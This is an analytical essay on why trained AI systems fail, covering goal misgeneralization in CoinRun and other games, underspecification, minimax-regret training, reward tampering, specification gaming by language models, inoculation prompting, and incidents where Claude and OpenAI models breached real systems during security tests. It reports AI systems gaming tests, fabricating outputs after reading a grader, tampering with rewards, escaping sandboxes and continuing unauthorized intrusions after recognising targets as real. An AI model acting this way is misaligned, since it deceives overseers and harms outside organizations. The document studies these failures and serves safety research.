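The designers of CoinRun's reward made no obvious mistake, since they wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue from cases like this that a correct specification is not enough to produce a correct goal. They consider two possible versions of a network that get the same score in training but perform differently elsewhere. The score can't determine which one the developers get, so that depends on the learner's inductive biases (its tendency to find some solutions more easily than others) and on chance. On this account, the feedback was "underspecified" rather than incorrect, because several goals fitted it.

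"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system could still have achieved the intended goal. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order. In training, it was often accompanied by a bot that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers substituted a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the penalties it was receiving, and did far worse than an agent acting at random. By contrast, when they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which the paper classes as a failure of capability.

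The shift can also come from running a system for longer. In another of their games, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. Only apples earn points, but the agent can pick up shields for protection. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always around, and then let it play for 200. In the longer episodes it often destroyed all the monsters, but then went on collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not do this, because they had experienced levels without monsters.

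In a game about chopping trees, the agent caused the distribution shift by getting better at chopping. While it was clumsy, getting faster always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree, and few grew back. This is an example of Jackson's point that a machine changes its environment, but it is more complicated because the agent was still learning.

The same paper offers InstructGPT, a language model trained on people's preferences, as a possible case. The model gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its developers wanted it to be harmless. It may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and then answered harmful ones the same way. But its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded harmful answers directly. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, because that depends on what feedback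 the model received.

Training could even produce an agent that has a correct model of everything except what it is supposed to want. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an intended and an unintended goal that make the same policies optimal in every training situation but diverge sharply in some other situation. If training can return any capable agent that does well in the training situations, it can return one that pursues the unintended goal. In CoinRun, such an agent could know exactly where the coin is and still run past it.

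This proof shows that such an agent is possible, but not that it is likely. Shah and colleagues say much the same about their own examples, many of which they designed to display the failure. The distinction between misspecified and misgeneralized goals has nonetheless become standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats them as separate ways for a model to become misaligned, and still uses the coin example to illustrate misgeneralization.

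Definitions of goal misgeneralization are still somewhat loose. Langosco and colleagues require that a policy look more like it is pursuing some reward than like an arbitrary mechanism, and that it earn a low reward in the new environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that their definition makes goal-directedness precise but does not specify how low the reward must be.

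### Models that tie in testing and differ in use

Something similar happens in systems that nobody would describe as having goals. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. They illustrate this with a standard model of epidemics. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected people grows at a rate of

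β − 1/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. Suppose that it is 0.1 per day. With β = 0.2 and D = 10, the model predicts that about 15 percent of the population will be infected at the peak. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, it fits the early counts just as well and predicts a peak of about 1.5 percent. Which pair of values the training process returns can depend on where it started searching.

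They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines arbitrary choices such as the network's initial weights. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones well.

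All 50 copies received the same pixelated images, so this change in the environment can explain why accuracy fell for all of them. Some copies did better than others because of differences between the learners, which arose only during training.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with failures in which the training data favour the wrong solution. For example, a classifier for skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training images, so the most accurate model for those images would use them. More thorough training on the same images would not have helped. The false assumption here is about the environment, that images in use will carry the same marks.

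Training must have left something open if identically trained models behave differently in use, but it may also be underspecified when they all fail in the same way. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour across several random seeds in each of their experiments, even though it was impossible to tell from the training levels whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level. The learner's inductive bias consistently favoured going right.

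### A false premise about the environment or about the learner

The coin was always at the end of the level during training, and this determined what the agent learned even though the written reward did not rely on it. Training adjusts a network according to the rewards it earns. In the training levels, going to the end and fetching the coin led to the same reward, so training on those rewards could not separate the two goals, and the agent learned the easier one. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal is easier to learn if it depends on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent rewards.

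In the relation W, L, Opt(r) ⊢ R, the false premise could go in either of two places, depending on how much we ask of the learner:

- *A weak L:* training finds a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward in levels like the training ones. To deduce R, we also need a W which states that the levels in use are like the training ones. In CoinRun, this L is true and W is false.
- *A strong L:* training finds a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward in every level the agent may meet. We then need no statement about where the coin will be. In CoinRun, this L is false.

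The choice should depend on what the system is for. If an agent will only play levels with the coin at the end, the weak L is enough, and someone should check that the levels stay that way. But developers usually want a system to handle situations it did not encounter in training. They cannot also assume that every new situation will resemble the old ones, so they must be relying on something closer to the strong L. In CoinRun, the agent is meant to get the coin wherever it is, so the false premise belongs in L.

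A defender of the false-assumption view could reply that the designers relied on a false statement about the training levels, such as "the coin's position varies independently of the wall". Anyone could have checked this without knowing what the designers wanted. Writing it down would have been useful, and varying the coin's position in just 2 percent of levels would have greatly reduced the problem, but someone would have had to think of it. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features stay fixed during training. An assistant that learned to book Alice's dinners before 2020 would have trained entirely in a world without a pandemic, and might keep booking restaurants after she asked for video calls. Even a complete list of fixed features would not show which ones the system had come to depend on, or how much variation would prevent this, because both are facts about the learner.

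Jackson's scheme has no natural place for such facts. A programmer can read a specification, write a program and compare the two, so W only needs to describe the environment. When a machine learns, its designers have to predict what it will do before it exists. This prediction is indicative, like W, but it describes the machine. One could instead treat the training algorithm as part of the environment, since Jackson allows the boundary to depend on what the developers are building. L would then resemble his statement that the lift car starts to rise when the motor goes on. However, the trained policy would be on both sides of the boundary, as something the environment produces and as the machine that has to satisfy R. Also, nobody can predict which goal a network will learn as reliably as engineers can predict how a lift motor will respond.

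### Training on the levels where two goals diverge

If developers cannot predict which goal a system will learn, they could try to train it in situations where the wrong goal fails. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to do this without knowing the wrong goal in advance. They consider a true goal and a proxy goal (here, one the agent might learn by mistake), and classify each level of a game as follows:

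- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than a chosen amount C.

Suppose a mouse should find cheese but might learn to go to the corner instead. A level with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because both goals lead to the same place. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. Let α be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training and β the proportion in use. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

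Ordinary training maximizes the average return over the training levels, and in practice stops within a small distance ε of the maximum. Suppose finding the cheese earns 1 and 1 percent of the training levels have the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99, and a perfect mouse averages 1. If ε is 0.02, both count as successfully trained. Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this example. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is at most ε, ordinary training could produce a policy that, when deployed, is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than βC of the true return.

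The alternative is to minimize *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy in a given level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the expected true return of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the current policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. The corner-seeking mouse has an average regret of 0.01 in the original levels, but the adversary can train it exclusively on levels with the cheese outside the corner, where the mouse's regret is 1.

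Under Theorem 2, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment, for any mixture of levels. A perfect policy has no regret in any level, so the minimum is zero and the policy's regret is at most ε in every level. This version assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, and the paper gives a slightly weaker bound for partial observation.

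The experiments used three kinds of maze. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for the dish. The third was a game of keys and chests in which only opening chests earned a reward. In training, chests usually outnumbered keys, so an agent could do well by collecting every key it found. The researchers varied α from 0.001 to 10 percent, and also tried 0 and 100 percent.

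With ordinary training, agents learned the wrong goal until about 10 percent of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal in the corner and keys games, and about 1 percent in the dish game. Two percent had been enough in CoinRun, so the amount of variation an agent needs differs by task.

The regret-based methods generally worked with fewer distinguishing levels. PLR stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and reuses them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the corner game, every version of these methods worked when 1 percent of the levels were distinguishing. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it avoided the wrong goal in all three games at every proportion of distinguishing levels above zero. ACCEL could succeed even if none of the original levels were distinguishing, when its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing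 one.

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each level, which is rarely feasible outside small mazes. The practical versions instead used the highest return any policy had achieved in that level so far. In the keys game, this made ACCEL worse than ordinary training. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom did well there by chance. The estimate of the best return was therefore too low, and the method underestimated the agent's regret. The theorem still depends on an assumption about the learner, that training gets close to the lowest worst-case regret, and the experiments show that this assumption can be false.

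It also depends on the adversary being able to choose the levels the agent meets in use, so someone has to specify the range of situations, much as the operational design domain of a self-driving car defines where it may drive. The reward must also be right in the distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases.

In *Inverse Reward Design*, a robot's designer, Alice, forgets to penalize lava. Suppose the adversary can create levels with lava. Driving straight across it is optimal under her reward, so it causes no regret, and the adversary gains nothing by choosing those levels. A robot that took a detour would have positive regret, and training would discourage the detour. Minimax-regret training can therefore correct a system that learned the wrong goal from a good reward, but if the reward itself is bad, it makes the system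 follow that reward more reliably.

### Finding out what a learner will do

Developers can examine what a system has learned before they use it, instead of relying on an unexamined L. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a method that produces a policy in the form of a decision tree, a series of simple tests that people can read much more easily than a large network. In its example, an agent learned to avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that the policy depended on these fixed positions, and later tests confirmed that the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Getting stuck is arguably a failure of capability rather than the pursuit of another goal, but the tree revealed the hidden dependence either way.

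Another approach is to look for regularities across many trained systems. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained some agents on a second object. They tested 108 of these agents with 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had not appeared in training, and recorded which object each agent reached first.

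The agents' choices between two objects were fairly consistent, even though the reward had never required them to make such choices. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. For about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object did not have. A developer who examined only the final reward would therefore miss part of what had shaped the agent.

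They then predicted these preferences from the training history alone. Their model represents an agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulates how training changes them. They fitted only 57 parameters to model a larger set of 298 agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. This is a step towards an L that someone could write down and test before training a new system.

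The evidence comes from one type of network, one training algorithm and small mazes, with one random seed for each agent, and other choices may matter a great deal. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, following colour over shape. Both teams used the same training algorithm in mazes, so a rule about which features a network will follow can be accurate for one set of objects and wrong for another.

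## Systems that exploit an assumption, and whether stating it stops them

The water on the runway at Warsaw would have been there whatever the aircraft's software did. Engineers usually rely on this kind of independence. If wheels fail to turn on one landing in ten thousand, an aircraft whose logic assumes that they always turn will be in trouble about once in ten thousand landings. Training can remove this independence, because if a false assumption lets some policy earn more reward than it should, training tends towards that policy. On this view, optimization is the main cause of specification gaming, which can occur even when the designer's assumptions were as good as those behind an ordinary machine.

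A small calculation shows how much difference a search can make. Suppose that one plan in a thousand exploits a gap in the design, and that every such plan earns more reward than any honest one. A system that picks a single plan at random exploits the gap 0.1 percent of the time. A system that tries n random plans and keeps the best does so with probability

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This is about 63 percent for a thousand plans and over 99.99 percent for ten thousand, although the environment is the same in every case.

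Real training does not draw plans at random, but more capable systems often find exploits that weaker ones miss, as Pan and colleagues' larger networks did. NIST, the US standards agency, mentions a similar result for language models. When researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common tests, more capable models generally cheated more often.

A defender of the false-assumption view can accept all this. The statement "no plan earns more than the best honest plan" was false before the search began, because otherwise the search could not have found a plan that earned more. Designers could prevent the failure by making the statement true or by optimizing less. The defender has a harder time accounting for assumptions that are true when the system starts and become false because of what the system does.

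### Assumptions that the system makes false

We can tell whether a system made an assumption false by asking whether the assumption would have stayed true if the system had done its task as intended. In the StarCraft benchmark, the assumption that enemy units do not recover from damage was false however the agents fought, so the agents did not make it false. In *NetHack*, the assumption that anything that looks like the Oracle is the Oracle was true until the agent ate a monster that causes hallucinations.

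A statement that the system can make false is not strictly indicative, because its truth depends on what the system does. We can fix this by rewording the statement to rule out the system's influence, as in "nothing the agent can do will make another monster look like the Oracle". This new statement was false from the start, and any assumption that a system makes false can be reworded in the same way. The false-assumption view can therefore cover all these cases, but the rewording makes W much harder to check. Someone who inspected the game before the agent began would have found the original statement true. To discover that the reworded one was false, they would have had to consider everything the agent could do, and training may explore those possibilities more thoroughly than a person can.

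Reward tampering means raising the reward by changing how it is computed or what it is computed from, instead of doing the task. The hallucination trick is a mild example, since it changed the appearances that the test for success relied on. In more serious cases, the system changes the reward function itself. The term Opt(r) treats r as fixed, so if rₜ is the reward that the computer actually records at step t, the design relies on

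rₜ(x, a) = r(x, a) for every t

Krakovna and colleagues note that this holds for an agent confined to a simulator. In the real world, however, every objective has a physical form, such as a computer file or the preferences in somebody's head, and an agent may be able to change it. Suppose honest work earns 1 per step for 100 steps. A policy that spends 10 steps getting control of the file and then has the computer record 1,000 for each of the remaining 90 steps earns 90,000. If training reinforces whatever the computer records, choosing a better r will not help, because the policy can overwrite that too. A wrong objective is therefore a poor explanation of this kind of failure.

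Tampering with people's preferences is harder to define. Krakovna and her co-authors imagine a traffic system that is supposed to satisfy its users. They see no clear distinction between the system giving users better directions and nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. Designers cannot simply require the system to leave preferences alone, because a driver who learns that the car park at the beach is full may be glad to go somewhere else. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, which depends on what people want.

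### The same problem in program synthesis

Systems can falsify assumptions even when no learning is involved. In reactive synthesis, a tool automatically constructs a program that responds to its environment. The user supplies an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G that the program should provide, and the tool looks for a program that makes "if A, then G" true. In logic, this statement is false in only one of four cases:

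| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| G is true | Success | Success |
| G is false | Failure | Success |

A program can therefore succeed by making A false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured. He can keep his promise by winning or by injuring one of his own players.

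In another of their examples, a program has to grant every request at the next step. The user assumes that the environment will keep making requests forever but will never repeat a request before receiving a grant. A program that grants nothing satisfies this specification. After the first request, the environment has to wait for a grant that never comes, so it cannot keep making requests and the assumption is false.

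Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that synthesis tools regularly produce such programs. They used a standard tool to write a program controlling a robot in a six-cell maze shared with a second robot. The first robot had to keep visiting two corners, and the user assumed that the second robot would keep visiting the other two. The program made the first robot stay permanently in one of the second robot's corners. Neither robot could then do its job, but the program was formally correct.

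The synthesis tools can count a system as successful when it makes its own assumption false, because their goal is an implication, which holds whenever the assumption is false. Jackson's relation W, S ⊢ R avoids this problem because it does not treat a false W (the assumptions about the world) as success.

One remedy is to rely only on assumptions that the program cannot break, which *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) calls "ensurable". *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) proposes computing in advance the positions from which a system could falsify its safety assumptions. Majumdar and his co-authors allow assumptions that the program could break, but require that the program always leave the environment a way to fulfil them. Their algorithm found the sensible solution to the maze, in which the robots take turns to pass.

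This last requirement cannot be written as another goal for each run of the program, because two programs can produce the same run even though only one of them left the environment a way to fulfil its assumption. A reward based only on what happened in a run would have the same limitation.

The parallel with reinforcement learning is imperfect, since most reward functions do not contain an "if A". A policy gains nothing from making an assumption false unless doing so leads to more reward. But designers could create the problem by writing their assumptions into the objective. If they excused a cleaning robot from cleaning whenever its dust sensor was broken, the robot could avoid penalties for dirty floors by breaking the sensor.

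### Prohibiting exploits in the prompt

Designers can tell a language model what they want in words, which makes it easier to test whether more explicit instructions prevent exploitation. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. Two of them are easy and hard versions of the same programming task. The last column of the table below gives one way to state the assumption behind each score.

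| Setting | Exploit | What the score takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Withholding a feedback link from unhappy customers | All customers have the same chance to give a rating |
| Data entry | Inventing a summary of a missing article | An answer in the right format summarizes a real article |
| Email assistant | Hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant | The advice does not depend on how an email affects the assistant |
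| Sales | Recording invalid sales to reach a quota | Recorded sales are valid |
| Programming (easy and hard) | Passing a test that expects a wrong result | The tests are correct |
| Multiple choice: known score | Choosing a wrong answer that the prompt says will score well | The highest-scoring answer is correct |
| Multiple choice: rewarded action | Choosing a misaligned action that earns a high reward | The rewarded action is acceptable |

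Every frontier model tested exploited the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often.

Reinforcement learning seems to have contributed to this behaviour. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first further to reason before answering. The second model exploited specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in non-coding settings and 301 percent in coding settings. Some of this may reflect greater competence, because the first models sometimes could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers also could not tell how much came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

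Giving a model more room to reason had a weaker effect. For some models, "low" effort meant 2,480 tokens of reasoning and "high" meant 16,000 (a token is a word or part of a word). All six models in this comparison exploited more at high effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits. These results fit better with the idea that optimization during training produces a tendency to exploit, which the model then carries into new tasks. We would expect a larger and more consistent effect if exploits came mainly from a search the model runs while answering.

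The researchers then told the models explicitly not to use the exploit. In the customer-service setting, they added to the prompt that the model should share the link however the conversation went. These prohibitions reduced the exploit rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. Exploits nearly disappeared in the sales setting but fell much less in the programming tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that people who deploy models do not usually know every possible exploit, so they could not write such specific prohibitions.

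The prohibitions are optative statements, but another change to the prompt came closer to stating an assumption. The original data-entry prompt was written as if every task were possible. The modified version told the model to leave out any task that turned out to be impossible, and the exploit rate in this setting fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for the other models. A similar option worked less well in the programming tasks. Across these settings combined, it greatly reduced exploits by OpenAI's and xAI's models but made little difference to the others or slightly increased their rates.

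The programming tasks resisted both changes because the models already had evidence that one test contradicted the description of the problem. They could make several attempts, and after each failure they could see what the tests expected. The exploit was available because the tests were falsely assumed to be correct, but a model that has noticed the contradiction and passes the test anyway does not need to be told about it. In one run of the data-entry task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article was missing, read the program that would grade its work, and then made up a summary in the required format.

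When NIST checks whether a test result is valid, it defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, regardless of whether the model knew or should have known that a solution was unacceptable. This is a sensible way to judge a measurement, but it cannot distinguish a model that misunderstood its task from one that understood and exploited it.

### Allowing exploits during training

A more surprising approach is to ask for the exploit during training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, consider training data that teach a useful skill together with a bad habit. They leave the answers unchanged but edit the prompts to ask for the bad habit, then return to ordinary prompts after training. They describe this as changing the instructions to match the training signal instead of improving the signal to match the intended task.

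One experiment trained a small language model on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer and did not solve the general problem. When the training prompts included an instruction to hard-code the answer, the model later wrote more correct programs and fewer hard-coded ones than a model trained on the same programs with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions tested, it even did better than before training, although every training example was hard-coded.

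Two other experiments come closer to stating an assumption about the world. In the first, a model learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4, and other reviews always had a lower one. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on it would do badly. Training prompts that described the pattern, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews", greatly reduced the loss of accuracy, and the best prompt prevented most of it. Prompts that described a similar pattern for food or shoe size helped much less.

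This result suggests that a language model may rely less on a coincidence, such as the coin's fixed position in CoinRun, if its training prompts describe that coincidence. The CoinRun agent cannot read a prompt, so its designers have to vary the coin's position during training.

The other experiment used arithmetic problems for which the user had already proposed an answer. The answer was always right in training, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Stating in the training prompts that the user's answer was correct weakened this habit. Telling the model to say that the answer was correct worked poorly, but the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was effective. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made that prompt much less effective, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can be brittle.

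These experiments trained models to imitate examples, but a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its findings. Models that learned to exploit their rewards also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Describing the exploits as acceptable in the training prompts reduced this wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn during pretraining to associate cheating with being bad in general, and that permission to cheat breaks this association.

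### Does a reward carry presuppositions?

A presupposition is something that a statement takes for granted. "The lift has stopped again" presupposes that it stopped before. Inoculation prompting gives some reason to think that training signals have presuppositions too, because the wording of the prompt affects what a model learns from a reward. Suppose a prompt asks for a working program and the reward goes to any program that passes the tests. This combination presupposes that programs which pass the tests work. When that is false, training favours answers that go against the request. Asking only for a program that passes the tests removes the conflict, because the request then matches the reward.

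But the effect depends heavily on the learner. The boat-racing agent in CoastRunners had no prompt, so there was no way to tell it during training that circling was allowed. A language model has already learned from human writing what cheating is and what kind of character cheats. How it will generalize from a reward and a prompt is therefore a learner assumption, and belongs in L.

"Exploits are allowed here" changes what the model is supposed to do rather than describing the environment, so the Anthropic result could equally support the view that the original objective was wrong. The restaurant experiment is better evidence for presuppositions because its prompts described the training data and did not grant permission.

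Dubiński and colleagues also question whether models treat these prompts as premises at all. They trained GPT-4.1 on a data set that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, written in a distinctive format. When they later asked for the same format, models trained without an added instruction called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts nearly eliminated this in most of the trained models, as long as later prompts left the sentence out. When the researchers put it back, the rate was close to 100 percent. The behaviour also often returned when the prompt said the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

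If the model had learned to treat the training sentence as an explanation for its unusual answers, it should not respond to the opposite instruction in this way, so the sentence seems to have worked partly as a cue. But the results varied greatly between training runs, and with a different training prompt the behaviour returned only when the later prompt was very similar to it.

The cue effect was weaker under conditions more like Anthropic's training. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions, with a training prompt that asked for them. When the false answers came from another model, GPT-4.1 later gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time if the training prompt was present. When it had trained on its own answers, the rate was 11.6 percent, and a prompt with the opposite meaning had no effect. Training on written reasoning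 as well as answers also weakened the effect, reducing DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the training prompt from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. But training on its own answers did not substantially help Qwen3-32B, and none of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

The evidence suggests that what a language model learns from a reward depends on the prompt's description of the situation. It does not show that the reward contains a fixed set of assumptions that designers could identify and correct.

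### Evaluations that were not isolated

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environments.

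W: The machines in the evaluation have no internet access.

This is a claim about the environment, and it was false before Claude did anything. Someone could have checked it without knowing what the evaluators wanted. The designers wrote this assumption down, unlike those behind the slipping robot or the StarCraft reward, but that did not prevent the failure. Writing it down probably made things worse, since the prompt gave Claude a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic says Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said there was internet access.

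The prompt also lacked an optative statement limiting where Claude could look for the secret. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had made clear which systems were in and out of scope. A clear rule about scope might therefore have prevented the incidents even though W was false.

The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened. Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

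- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's system. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It did not stop in any of the four.
- Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Its written reasoning had noted that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.
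- An internal research model searched widely for other targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped.

The false statement explains how all six runs began, but less about how some continued. Opus 4.7 found out that its target was real and carried on, so correcting W might not have stopped it. Mythos 5 worked out what the evaluators would want if the internet were real, but was wrong about whether it was. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison between models.

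Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has an interest in that conclusion, and its account relies mostly on transcripts that outsiders had not seen when the account was published. At the time, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was still conducting its own investigation.

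Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then gained access to systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The assumption that the test environment was isolated was false from the start in Anthropic's tests, but in OpenAI's it held until the models broke out. A further assumption, that OpenAI's environment had no flaw a model could use to escape, had been false all along. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before testing began would have helped to reveal its mistake. The same check might have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's environment, because there was no open route until the models created one.

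## How to tell a false assumption from a wrong objective

We can blame any failure of a trained system on a false assumption by saying that its designers assumed the reward was right in every state the system reaches, and that the failure proves them wrong. This explanation fits the boat circling in the lagoon, the flipped Lego block and the traffic planner's mistaken weight equally well. But because it fits every possible failure, it doesn't help anyone know what to look for. The false-assumption view is useful only if it can offer a more informative diagnosis.

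The rival accounts can also be made to fit any failure. We can call any failure a wrong objective, because some other reward would have penalized that behaviour. We can also blame any failure on the learner, because some other policy would have done what people wanted and training did not find it. Being able to redescribe a failure in one account's terms is therefore not evidence for or against that account. To choose between the accounts, we have to restrict what counts as a cause under each.

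### Finding the faulty premise

The redescription makes a wrong objective look like a false premise by adding the premise "if W, L and Opt(r) are true, then R is true" to the argument W, L, Opt(r) ⊢ R. Adding a premise like this makes any argument valid.

Even when the reasoning is valid, a failure does not show which premise is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about experiments in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny, fast projectiles. This, together with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. According to Duhem, the experiment showed that at least one of these claims was wrong, but not which. He compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer an illness from symptoms that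 affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

Developers who train agents in a simulator can change one part of the setup and train again, but a change that removes a failure does not necessarily identify the faulty part. In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rounded the agent's accelerations to coarser or finer steps. With finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. Coarser controls would therefore have reduced the harm, even though the fault was in the reward, which the researchers had deliberately written badly, and nobody had a false belief about the controls.

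Designers can also change R, as many people would in the glucose experiment, whereas a physicist cannot decide that light should have travelled faster in water.

Duhem thought that some choices about which hypothesis to reject were better than others. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem's position does not imply that we can save any hypothesis by adjusting something else. Duhem expected "good sense" to settle such disputes eventually. After Foucault's experiment, the physicist Biot gave up the projectile theory, even though logic did not require it.

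The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives less reason for optimism about good sense. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same move when Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Good sense could not have told them in advance that the move would work for Uranus but not for Mercury. Astronomers did at least know where to point a telescope to check each proposal, whereas designers who assume that a reward is right in every state the system reaches have no such guide to where to look.

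### Three tests

A proposed assumption is worth considering if it gives people something definite to examine. The tests below are one way to check this. They do not come from the works discussed here, so they have no track record.

- *Wording*: can someone state the assumption without mentioning what is wanted?
- *Inspection*: can someone check it without running the trained system?
- *Repair*: would making it true, with the reward unchanged, remove the failure?

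The wording test keeps optative statements, which describe what we want to be true, out of W. OpenAI's assumption that the CoastRunners score would reflect the goal of finishing the race fails the test because it mentions the goal. The statement "A target stays down once a boat has hit it" passes because it describes only how the game behaves.

The inspection test separates assumptions about the environment from assumptions about the learner, because people should be able to check an assumption about the environment before the machine exists. Checking can still be very hard, as it was with the flaw that let OpenAI's models out of their test environment.

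The repair test checks whether the assumption is relevant. The designers of a boat-racing agent may have many false beliefs about the game that don't affect what the boat does.

The statement "This reward is right in every state the system reaches" fails the wording test because "right" refers to what people want. It fails the inspection test because nobody knows which states the system will reach until they train it. It passes the repair test, but only because making it true amounts to declaring that there is no failure.

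The table applies the tests to some cases from earlier sections. Its last column gives the opposite repair, which is to change only the reward.

| Case | Proposed assumption | Wording | Inspection | Repair | Would a different reward also work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | A target stays down once a boat has hit it | Pass | Pass | Probably | Yes |
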